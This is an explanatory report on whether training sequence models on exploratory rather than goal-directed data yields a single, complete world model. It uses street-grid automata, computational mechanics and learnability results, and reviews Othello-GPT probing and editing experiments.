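# Does exploratory training data give sequence models a single, complete world model?

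## What world models, exploratory data and unified representations are

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models do this with text, but the method works on any list of symbols, such as the moves of a chess game or the turns of a taxi ride. These lists record actions but not the situations in which they were taken, so a chess transcript contains no board and a list of turns contains no street map. In some experiments, a network that saw only the actions still learned to represent the board or the map. Researchers call such an internal representation a world model. They disagree about how good these representations are and which training sequences produce the best ones. One proposal is that varied, aimless sequences work better than expert ones because they show everything the rules allow.

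### Predicting the next move

Each item in a sequence is a token. Given any history of tokens, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all the networks in this debate are transformers, which pass the history through a stack of layers. The numbers a layer computes are its activations.

During training the network pays a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability q that it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is −log₂ q. A move to which the network gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a move at one eighth costs 3 bits, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If the data continue a history h with the move a at the frequency p(a | h), the average loss after that history is

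L(h) = −Σₐ p(a | h) log₂ q(a | h) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q).

Here H(p) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. D(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true frequencies and is zero only when the two agree, so H(p) is the lowest possible loss. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses this minimum to score networks that play variants of the board game Othello. The score is 1 when the loss equals H(p) and 0 when the network does no better than giving every move equal probability.

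Training therefore pushes q towards p, and no term in the loss directly rewards representing a board or a map. A network might match the frequencies by tallying which moves tend to follow which, or it might infer the current situation and derive the likely moves from that. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that we can infer little from the training objective about how a network meets it.

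### Worlds with hidden states

A history's state is the situation it has led to. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, formalize this idea with a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a set of moves, a starting state and a transition rule that gives the next state for each state and move. They add a rejecting state. Every illegal move leads to it, and no move leads out of it. A history is legal if it never enters the rejecting state.

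A small street grid illustrates the parts. It has two rows of four junctions, numbered from left to right, with 1 to 4 in the top row and 5 to 8 in the bottom row. Two-way streets join each junction to its direct neighbours. The states are the eight junctions, and the moves are north, south, east and west. The corner junctions 1, 4, 5 and 8 allow two moves each and the other four allow three, which makes 20 directed moves. From junction 1, a driver can go east to 2 or south to 5, while north and west lead to the rejecting state.

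A driver who starts at junction 1 and goes east, then south, arrives at junction 6, as does one who goes south, then east. From there, the same moves are legal for both. This makes the state useful to a predictor, because the 10,946 legal ten-move rides from junction 1 end at only four junctions.

The opposite mistake is to confuse junctions that look alike. Junctions 2 and 3 both allow east, west and south, so checking only the next move cannot distinguish them. But moving east twice is legal from 2 and illegal from 3. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, in an automaton with no redundant states, any two distinct states have some sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues based their compression and distinction tests on this theorem.

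The state needed for prediction can include more than a position on a map. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines random walks on a grid, where each walk must reach a fixed endpoint after a fixed number of steps. The best prediction depends on the walker's position relative to the endpoint and on the number of steps left, which a map doesn't show.

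### Unified, complete and sound

Claims that a network has "recovered the map" tend to combine several properties. A world model is unified if it has only one representation of each state, whichever history led there. It is complete if it contains every state and every legal move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) formally defines soundness, a property of the sequence model's predictions. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a legal sequence s, and let m(s) be the move the sequence model selects, usually its most probable one. The sequence model is sound if m(s) belongs to W(s) for every legal s that has a legal continuation.

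On the street grid, a model could track the current junction correctly and always predict the clockwise move: east along the top row, south from 4 to 8, west along the bottom row, and north from 5 to 1. Such a model is sound and merges histories correctly, but it is far from complete because it contains only 8 of the 20 moves.

Conversely, a lookup table can be accurate without being unified. Suppose someone lists every legal ride up to some length and writes the legal next moves beside each. Within that length the table is sound and omits no legal move, but east-south and south-east are in separate rows with nothing to link them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a similar example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, and they see little point in crediting it with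 a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues count a world as recovered when the sequences that a model can generate after each history are exactly the legal ones. A full enough table passes this test of outputs, and only inspecting its internals would show that it never merges histories.

A model can also merge histories that lead to the same state without tracking that state. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven tall columns until the board is full. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of one seventh treats any two histories with the same board alike, but only because it treats all histories alike. It has a single state, whereas the game has a great many, and it holds no information about the board. With columns 1,000 discs high, it still names a legal move in more than 99% of states, but it names an illegal one soon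 after a column fills up.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) report the remaining combination, a good map in a model that is not sound, in a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan. They recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections from the model's internal representations of them. The transformer still made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides when destinations were much further away than in training.

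Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold, which implies that no learner can, in general, recover a sound and complete model from samples, even for the simple languages that finite automata describe. Soundness alone remains possible in principle under reasonable assumptions. Gold's result applies to a learner that must handle every such language after seeing only legal examples. It does not rule out that a learner could recover one small grid if it started with, say, a limit on the number of junctions.

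### Exploratory and curated data

Exploratory data are trajectories produced without a goal or a filter for quality, such as random legal moves or random walks. Curated data come from skilled or goal-directed behaviour. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on random games and, for curated data, on high-quality games, games by the chess engine Stockfish, and human games from the website Lichess. The difference is a matter of degree. For example, Vafa and colleagues generated taxi rides over the same map of Manhattan in three ways: as shortest routes, as random walks, and as shortest routes computed after perturbing the street lengths, which fall between the other two.

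Policy entropy measures one side of this difference. A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) that the driver or player chooses the move a after the history h. If d(h) is the share of all choices that occur after h, then

H(π) = −Σₕ d(h) Σₐ π(a | h) log₂ π(a | h),

in bits per move. A driver who picks evenly among three streets contributes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a driver who always takes the same street contributes none. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, entropy is a core signal of exploration, as *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) notes.

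Coverage is the share of states and legal moves that appear in the data, together with how evenly they appear. Data can have high entropy and low coverage, or the reverse. A driver who stays on the block formed by junctions 1, 2, 5 and 6 and tosses a coin at each one generates one bit of entropy per move but covers only 8 of the 20 legal moves. A driver who follows one fixed tour along every street in both directions covers all 20 with zero entropy, because the history always determines the next move.

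High entropy does not guarantee a world to learn. Strings of letters drawn uniformly at random from N, S, E and W have 2 bits of entropy per letter, the maximum for four symbols and more than any legal walk on the grid can reach. The best prediction always gives each letter a probability of one quarter, and the same continuations are possible after every history, so the automaton that generates the strings has a single state. Exploratory data vary unpredictably within constraints, and a model can learn those constraints only if the data follow them.

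Even random legal moves can be poor training data for some purposes. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) describes language-model agents that first learned from records of their own play in a box-pushing task and then trained for reward. When the experimenters replaced the agents' own play with uniformly random moves, the later reward training went substantially worse. Low coverage is a plausible reason, since random pushes seldom reach positions close to a solution. But the experiment is weak evidence about world models, because it measured later success at the task, not the quality of the internal map, and because the random records also had one fixed sentence in place of the agents' reasoning.

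### Reading a state from activations

Researchers test whether a network represents the state by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state from the network's activations. Balogh and Jelasity's chess probe assigns each of the 64 squares to one of 13 classes, one for an empty square and six for each side's types of piece.

Li and colleagues turned this practice into a definition. The world W, here the city with the taxi in it, produces the observations X, the list of turns, through an observation function α. The first part of the network, f₁, turns X into the activations Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into predictions. The activations contain a world model M if there is a simple function g such that

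g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every w in W,

where φ is a simple or humanly interpretable function from the full world to the simplified picture M, for example from the city to the taxi's current junction. In practice the equation holds only approximately. The demand for simplicity keeps the definition from being empty. The starting point and the list of turns already fix the junction, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute it from activations that merely copy the list.

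For the same reason, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover it directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none can recover it from the output. The small grid shows why the first condition matters. The taxi's column can be found by adding the moves east and subtracting the moves west, which is a linear operation on the input, so we would learn very little about the network from a linear probe that recovered the column. Chess is a better test because captures and promotions make the board a much more complicated function of the move list.

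A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Li and colleagues describe a case in which one part of the activations contains the world model, but only the other part feeds the later layers. Beckmann and Queloz add that a network that predicts a complex process well will have internal variables that correlate with the process, so correlation alone is not enough for representation. Researchers therefore use interventions, in which they edit the activations and check the output. For instance, Chawla and colleagues add a multiple of the probe's vector for a changed square, then compare the predicted moves with those the altered board would allow.

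Results of such edits vary. Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its goal and checked whether the next predicted move reached the goal from there. This worked for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, counting an intersection as a success if the edit worked in at least one eligible situation. Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their chess models, the board they could read from the model had no causal role. Li and colleagues call a world model "causally complete" when it fully determines the network's output, which is a separate matter from whether a map contains every street.

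*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) observes that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition. Some of the confusion comes from reinforcement learning, where the term usually means an explicit simulator. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a large network to model an agent's environment, then trained a small controller to perform a task with its help. The designers of such a system decide where the model sits and what it predicts. Nobody builds a world model into a sequence model, so researchers have to establish whether one exists. Li and colleagues require only that it represent the current state. In this report, a complete world model must also represent the moves that lead from state to state, just as a map includes streets as well as junctions.

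### The question in dispute

Some argue that training on exploratory data gives a sequence model a single, complete world model, because random play shows every legal move from every situation while expert play leaves many unseen. Readers on the forum LessWrong raised this difference early in the discussion of *large language models learn to represent the world*. Vafa and colleagues hold that the learned world models are incoherent, even when nearly every predicted move is legal. Beckmann and colleagues hold that the network's internal map can be accurate, and that errors arise when the network fails to track its position on that map.

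## The argument that exploratory data yields one complete model

The clearest statement of the case for exploratory data comes from Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*. They suggest that a network may need a world model to predict random walks well, whereas it can predict goal-directed routes with shortcuts that map contexts to solutions. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

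1. The best predictor reproduces the behaviour in the data.
2. If the player picks uniformly among the legal moves, the prediction depends only on the current state.
3. From goal-directed data, a learner cannot tell an illegal move from a legal one that nobody chooses.
4. When many histories lead to each state, one shared representation is cheaper than a separate record of each history.

Premises 1 and 2 are close to mathematical facts. Premise 3 holds for some goal-directed data but not all, and premise 4 is a claim about what training tends to produce.

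### The best predictor copies the behaviour

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the data, so the best predictor assigns each move a probability equal to how often the driver or player makes it.

This result covers only histories that occur in the data, because the loss does not constrain predictions after any others. It also describes a minimum that training may not reach, and the last remaining errors add very little to the loss. If a network spreads 1% of its probability over illegal moves and is otherwise perfect, its loss rises by −log₂ 0.99, or 0.0145 bits per move. For a random walk on the eight-junction grid, that is about 1% of a perfect predictor's loss.

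Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to every legal next move and to no others. Because this condition is exact, a model that is nearly right about the next move may still be far from right about the world. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments, the models with the largest training sets predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on test games, but an opponent that searched for weaknesses could still lead every one of them into illegal moves.

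### When only the state matters

Premise 2 leads to the central result. Let z(h) be the state that a history h leads to, and let k(z) be the number of legal moves in state z. A uniform player gives each of these moves the probability 1/k(z). Now take a continuation x of n moves that starts from the state z₀ = z(h) and passes through z₁, z₂ and so on. If every move in it is legal, its probability is

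P(x | h) = 1/k(z₀) × 1/k(z₁) × … × 1/k(zₙ₋₁),

and if any move is illegal, P(x | h) = 0. The history enters this formula only through z₀, so two histories that lead to the same state give every continuation the same probability.

For the converse, suppose that h and h′ lead to different states of the minimal automaton, the one with no redundant states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem then supplies a continuation that is legal after only one of the two histories. Uniform play gives it a positive probability after that history and zero after the other, so the two distributions of futures differ. Hence, under uniform legal play without a goal,

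P(· | h) = P(· | h′) if and only if z(h) = z(h′).

The proof needs only two conditions, both weaker than uniformly random play. Histories that lead to the same state have the same distribution of continuations as long as the player's choice depends only on the current state. Different states have different distributions as long as every legal move has some chance of being played. A player with strong preferences would satisfy both conditions if those preferences depended only on the current state and never ruled out a legal move.

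Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, defines the same classes without referring to rules or boards. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) put two histories in the same causal state when they have the same distribution over all possible futures. One can find these states by grouping histories that give the same forecast for the next symbol, then splitting the groups by their forecasts for the next two symbols, then three, and so on until the groups stop changing.

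For a random walk on the eight-junction grid, grouping by the probabilities of the next move gives six groups. Each corner has its own group, junctions 2 and 3 share one, and junctions 6 and 7 share another. Grouping by the next two moves separates the junctions in each pair. For example, the walker takes two steps west from junction 3 with probability 1/9, but can't do so from junction 2 because the second step is illegal. This gives eight groups, one per junction, and longer futures don't split them further.

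A network that confused junctions 2 and 3 would still correctly give each of the three legal moves a probability of one third. Its errors would start after a step west, which leads to a corner from junction 2 but to another three-way junction from junction 3. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. The six coarse groups lack this property, so a predictor that tracked only the groups would soon lose track of which group it was in. Training that scores one move at a time can therefore reward a network for learning information that helps predict later moves.

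Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill–Nerode boundary as the set of shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. These continuations can be hard to find by chance. For one pair of boards in their Connect-4 variant, the shortest boundary continuation is four moves long, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

### Behaviour adds and removes states

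A perfect predictor learns the world together with the behaviour of whoever moves through it. Suppose a driver chooses streets at random but never turns back along the street just used. All 20 directed moves still occur equally often in the long run. But the forecast at junction 2 now depends on whether the car came from junction 1, 3 or 6, so the process has 20 causal states, one for each directed move. A perfect predictor of this driver also gives every U-turn zero probability, although U-turns are legal on the grid. It would therefore fail Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery, even though its training data contain every street in both directions.

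Behaviour can also reduce the number of states needed for prediction. A driver who keeps going one block east and back produces the same alternating list of turns from any starting point with a neighbour to the east. Two states are enough to predict that list, and neither contains any information about the driver's location.

A goal adds states because the next turn depends on the destination. In the Manhattan data, each ride's sequence begins with its origin and destination. Vafa and colleagues' automaton has one state for every pair of current intersection and destination, plus a final state, so 4,580 intersections produce about 21 million states. The same construction gives the small grid 65 states.

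Human players add further hidden variables, such as skill. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that different users in the training data act like separate processes, so a model has to infer who is writing as well as the current state. By the same logic, a perfect predictor of human chess would make different predictions from two histories that lead to the same board if one of them revealed a weaker player. Those predictions would be correct, but they would look like a failure to merge histories.

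When a random walk is labelled with its destination, its next move is no longer uniformly random given that label. Vafa and colleagues started each random walk at an intersection drawn uniformly, chose a length between 3 and 100 moves, and put the walk's endpoint at the front of the sequence as its destination. On the small grid, a four-move random walk from junction 1 to junction 8 must follow one of the four shortest routes, so for a predictor given the destination and the length, the walk would look much like an efficient driver's route. Varying the length weakens this effect but does not remove it. The best forecast also depends on how many moves have already passed, because no walk exceeds 100 moves. The equivalence between states and futures therefore does not strictly hold for the Manhattan walks.

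### What goal-directed data leave out

The four shortest routes from junction 1 to junction 8 each consist of three moves east and one south, and differ only in where the driver turns south. A uniform choice among them carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits over four moves, or 0.5 bits per move. Together, the routes use 10 of the 20 directed moves, six east and four south. West never appears at junction 1, where it is illegal, or at junction 2, where it is legal. A city whose ten streets were all one-way, running east or south, would produce the same data, so no predictor trained only on these routes could distinguish the two cities. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, where next-token training on strong games gives a model no way to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

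A random walk uses all 20 moves. According to *The various facets of random walk entropy* (2010), the long-run share of time that such a walk spends at a node is proportional to the number of its neighbours. Each corner of the grid therefore receives 2/20, or 10%, of the visits, and each of the other junctions 3/20, or 15%. The entropy is

0.4 × log₂ 2 + 0.6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.35 bits per move.

This comparison favors the random walk, however, because it gives the other driver only one origin and one destination. Every street on this grid is the shortest route between its two ends, so the shortest routes between all pairs of junctions cover all 20 moves. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that goal-directed data must leave some streets out. If the driver travels between each of the 56 ordered pairs of junctions equally often and picks evenly among tied routes, the rarest move makes up 2.8%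 of the data and the most common 7.1%, compared with 5% for every move in the random walk. The driver covers every move even though, once the destination is known, the entropy is about 0.29 bits per move, about a fifth of the random walk's.

These routes still lack variety in the order of the moves. No shortest route contains a U-turn or goes around three sides of a block, so a car that reaches junction 2 from junction 1 never continues west. Cars that arrive from junction 3 do continue west, so a learner could infer that west is legal there, but only if it already treats both arrivals as the same junction. The loss never rewards it for doing so, because the case never comes up in training. The useful part of premise 3 therefore concerns moves that never follow a given history, even if they appear elsewhere in the data.

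### Where random walks are inefficient

Random walks spread slowly. On a straight street with 100 blocks, a random walker who starts at one end needs 10,000 moves on average to reach the other, while a driver heading there needs 100. Baumgartner and colleagues used 120-step walks on a four-by-four grid of junctions because a random walk is expected to take that long to visit all 16. A planned route can visit them in 15 moves. Vafa and colleagues largely avoid this problem on a map by starting walks at random points. In a game that always begins from the same position, random moves may seldom lead to situations that take skill to reach.

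Choosing evenly among the neighbouring junctions also doesn't maximize entropy over whole paths. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (2008) shows that the maximum entropy rate is the logarithm of λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which nodes are neighbours. On the small grid, λ is about 2.618, which gives 1.39 bits per move. Maximizing entropy can make coverage worse. On the small grid, the maximum-entropy walk favours well-connected junctions because they leave more routes open, and each corner's share of visits drops from 10% to 6.9%. On a large lattice with some links missing, such a walk can concentrate in a nearly circular region.

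| Behaviour on the eight-junction grid | Directed moves covered | Share of rarest and commonest move | Entropy, bits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes from 1 to 8 | 10 of 20 | 0% and 18.8% | 0.50 |
| Shortest routes between all pairs | 20 of 20 | 2.8% and 7.1% | 0.29, given the destination |
| Random walk without U-turns | 20 of 20 | 5% and 5% | 0.60 |
| Uniform random walk | 20 of 20 | 5% and 5% | 1.35 |
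| Maximal-entropy walk | 20 of 20 | 2.6% and 6.9% | 1.39 |

### Why a network might merge histories

Although states are equivalent to futures, a network need not represent histories that share a future as one state. Merging histories with different futures raises a predictor's loss, but keeping histories with the same future separate does not, provided that the predictor forecasts correctly after each. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that their model trained on random walks through Manhattan was much better at distinguishing states than at merging histories.

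Premise 4 fills this gap by appealing to economy. There are 165,580,141 legal twenty-move rides from junction 1, so a million training rides would include fewer than 1% of them. A network that learned each ride separately could not generalize to a new one. But all these rides end at one of four junctions, so a network that pooled rides ending at the same junction would have roughly 200,000 to 300,000 examples for each.

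Keeping only the causal state also saves a lot of memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory a set of states requires by the entropy of the current state. For the random walk on the grid, the eight causal states need about 2.97 bits no matter how long the ride lasts, while a full record of the ride grows by about 1.35 bits with every move. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes the causal states and the transitions between them as the only optimal predictor of minimal size.

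However, training minimizes loss, and it favors a small world model only indirectly, because the network has limited capacity and must handle unseen histories. A transformer also has less need for a compact memory than a network that reads one symbol at a time, because it can use all the earlier tokens at every step. Whether it forms one anyway has to be tested by experiment.

Shai and colleagues' experiments suggest that it can. They trained transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who cannot see the state can at best hold a belief state, a probability for each hidden state. If the row vector η contains these probabilities and the observer then sees the symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

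η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new beliefs add up to one. A passenger on the small grid who does not know the starting point updates in this way. After three moves east, the car is at junction 4 or 8 with equal probability, and a move south then places it at 8. When the starting point is known, as in a board game, there is no such uncertainty. Shai and colleagues therefore equate belief states with board positions, and give this as the reason transformers trained on Othello represent the board. As the example of the weaker player shows, belief states match board positions only if the players' choices depend on the board alone.

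One of their processes repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that depends on whether the two were equal. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit, as junctions 2 and 3 do for the next move. The transformer represented those states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but only loosely matched differences in the next-bit forecast (R² = 0.31).

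This supports the idea that next-token training can preserve distinctions that matter only later, but it does not show that the model keeps a single map in one place. The researchers could not recover the 36 belief states well from any one layer and had to combine the activations of all the layers. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so accurate prediction does not require a linear representation. Their processes had only three to five hidden states. For a realistic board game, the space of beliefs has more dimensions than the activations, so a transformer could represent it only in a compressed form that the theory does not yet describe.

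Baumgartner and colleagues compared exploratory and goal-directed training more directly. They trained transformers on four-by-four grids whose junctions had new two-letter names in every sequence. Unlike the taxi data, the sequences listed these names along with the directions, and the models had to work out each map from context. One model learned to continue random walks. The others read a walk and then produced the shortest path between two junctions.

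To see when a model stopped relying on past direction tokens, the researchers erased those tokens' activations at the input to a chosen layer. On loops of 4 to 12 moves, erasing them early reduced the random-walk model's performance almost to zero, but erasing them at layer 8 or later did no harm. By then the model had apparently combined the directions into a position. The shortest-path models' performance recovered only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, and these models depended on the direction tokens throughout.

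These results fit the argument, but the models differed in more than their data. The researchers calculated the shortest-path models' loss only on the answer, not on the walk before it, so these models were not trained to predict exploration. Further training with random walks as context helped one of them generalize to larger grids, but that model still relied on direction tokens. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of exploratory data from the effect of the task. The random-walk model also made errors, with accuracy falling from 100% after two or three steps to 71% at around 11, then rising above 96% beyond 30.

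### What a learner can identify from examples

The argument so far assumes that a learner can get close to the best predictor. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can always identify the rules from legal examples alone. In his model, the learner receives legal sequences one at a time and names a set of rules after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always correct.

Learning from examples can fail, for instance, when a driver circles a block and the rules either cap the number of laps at some unknown number or allow any number. An adversary shows the learner rides of one lap until it settles on a cap of one, as it eventually must to be right if the true cap is one. The adversary then adds rides of two laps until the learner settles on two, and continues in this way. The learner never stops changing its guess, even though the examples are a proper sample from a city without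 a cap.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that Gold's results distinguish this case from one in which the learner also sees illegal examples labeled as illegal. Limiting the number of junctions also helps, because it leaves finitely many possible street maps. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains that a learner can always eventually identify the right member of a finite list. But no number of examples set in advance is enough, because an adversary can withhold a street until after that many examples.

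A random walk does not systematically leave out legal moves, which is a real advantage of exploratory data. If west were legal at junction 2, a uniform walker would take it on about a third of visits, and the chance of not seeing it in 50 visits would be (2/3)⁵⁰, or less than two in a billion. Never seeing west in those visits is therefore strong evidence that it is illegal. If west were missing from an expert's routes, that might only mean the expert had no reason to go there. This reasoning still assumes that the learner knows which visits were to junction 2, and finding the states can itself be computationally hard. *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (Kontorovich, 2009) describes learning automata from labelled examples as intractable in the worst case but feasible for typical automata when the examples are random strings. Those examples include illegal strings, which next-move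 training does not provide.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that an easier task is always possible in principle. Their learner has to produce new legal sequences but not name the rules. For any countable list of infinite candidate languages, one algorithm eventually does this without error, even against an adversary. It may do so by drawing on an ever narrower part of the language, just as a driver can avoid illegal turns by only circling the grid clockwise. Later work made the task hard again by requiring the full range of legal sequences. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) reports that the strongest version of this requirement is as hard as identifying the language, so Gold's obstacle also applies to the completeness that exploratory data are supposed to provide.

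## Othello: a board state learned from random games

Othello meets the conditions of the argument from random play almost exactly. Every game starts from the same position, and a computer can generate millions of legal games in which neither side tries to win. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no legal move passes.

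These flips make the board a far more complicated function of the moves than a position on a street grid. The rows run from A to H and the columns from 1 to 8. At the start, black has discs on D4 and E5, and white has discs on D5 and E4. If black opens with C5, the disc on D5 turns black. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6, and a perfect predictor of uniformly random play gives each reply a probability of one third. If white chooses C4, D4 turns white, and black can then play C3, which turns both C4 and D4 black. A record of who played where would already give the wrong colour for C4, because white placed that disc one move earlier.

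### Random games and tournament games

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The network began with random weights, and nothing in the input showed that a board exists or which squares are neighbours.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on 20 million random games, with another 3.8 million for validation. They trained a second copy on roughly 112,000 tournament games between human players, which was 80% of a collection of about 140,500. The first copy therefore saw about 178 times as many games as the second, so any difference between them could come from the amount of data as easily as from its randomness.

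Accounts of the random games differ slightly. Li and colleagues describe them as a uniform sample from the leaves of the game tree, or complete games. Taken literally, this sampling favours moves that leave more ways to finish, much as the maximal-entropy walk favours well-connected junctions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, say the moves are chosen uniformly. The argument from the previous section works either way, because both procedures choose moves based only on the current state and never rule out a legal one.

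After training on random games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% after training on tournament games and 93.29% before any training. If errors were independent, about 0.6% of 60-move games would contain an illegal prediction after training on random games, compared with about 96% after training on tournament games.

To check whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so recall of whole move sequences cannot explain the performance. The test is less informative about whether the network relied on smaller regularities, since almost any local arrangement of discs that follows C5 can also arise after another opening.

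Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language-model architectures on subsets of the same two collections, so the two can be compared at equal numbers of games. With 20,000 games and no earlier training on language, all seven made fewer illegal predictions when trained on tournament games (4.8% to 17.7%) than on random games (23.7% to 37.8%). Error rates were still 7.7% to 16.3% with 2 million random games, compared with 3.6% to 5.7% with the full tournament collection, which had about 113,000 training games. They fell below 0.1% only with the full random collection of more than 23 million games.

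So on this measure, random games do not teach legal play better than the same number of tournament games. But the measure favours tournament games, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on unseen games of the kind it had trained on. Strong players probably return to familiar openings and types of position, where a model can produce a legal move without having learned the rules in general. Testing both kinds of model on the same positions would have been fairer.

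The pattern was similar when the models had to produce two moves in a row. With 20,000 training games, the models trained on tournament play had lower error rates, but with the full collections, the models trained on random games had error rates of 2.8% to 5.5%, compared with 21.9% to 28.1% for those trained on tournament play.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' activations by fitting a linear map from one model to another. After this alignment, the cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%, with no clear difference between the two kinds of data. They take this as strong evidence that the models learned the board. However, the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal predictions at least 23.7% of the time. Networks can resemble each other without representing the board correctly, so comparing activations with the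 actual position gives better evidence.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations for each class. Their nonlinear probe adds one hidden layer, so it can also combine activations in more complicated ways. The error rates below come from the best layer for each network and type of probe.

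| | Untrained network | Tournament games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | None | About 112,000 | 20 million |
| Illegal top predictions | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Squares misread by nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe misread about one square per board in the network trained on random games and about six in the network trained on tournament games. The second network therefore also contained a good deal of information about the board, although much less of it was accurate. In the untrained network, the nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one, which suggests that the nonlinear probe was not simply computing the board from scrambled moves.

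To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it. They took a position, chose one square and changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for that square. Each step of the edit was

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the activation vector, L is the probe's loss when the altered board is the target, and α sets the size of the step. Editing a single layer would probably fail, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves that still reflect the original board. The researchers therefore edited the activations at the latest move in one layer after another, and the best results came from starting at the fourth.

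They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed N moves, they took the N most probable predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 positions, predictions made with the edits averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without them. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

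The unreachable boards are particularly strong evidence. No training game contained them, so the network could not have learned which moves usually follow. Its predictions still changed as the rules of Othello require, which means the later layers could apply something close to those rules even to these boards.

The same technique shows how the training data affected each network's use of the board. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the network's most probable move fell. In their examples from the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on tournament games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which legal moves strong players prefer. These results come from illustrative positions rather than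 a systematic comparison.

### Mine and theirs

Linear probes did poorly in these experiments, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues found that the problem was the choice of labels. Using the same network trained on random games, they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with mine, theirs and empty as the labels, compared with at most 75.0% with black, white and empty.

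A little algebra explains the difference. Let r be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = r × t.

If a network stores r and t along separate directions, a linear probe can compute a weighted sum of them but not their product. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product, so it can recover the discs' colours even when the network encodes the board linearly as "mine" and "theirs". These relative labels also suit the task, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players and the network needs to learn it only once.

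Other parts of the network fit this account. Attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and Nanda and colleagues found some that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They also found that first-layer heads pass on information about which squares have been played. After that step alone, a linear probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

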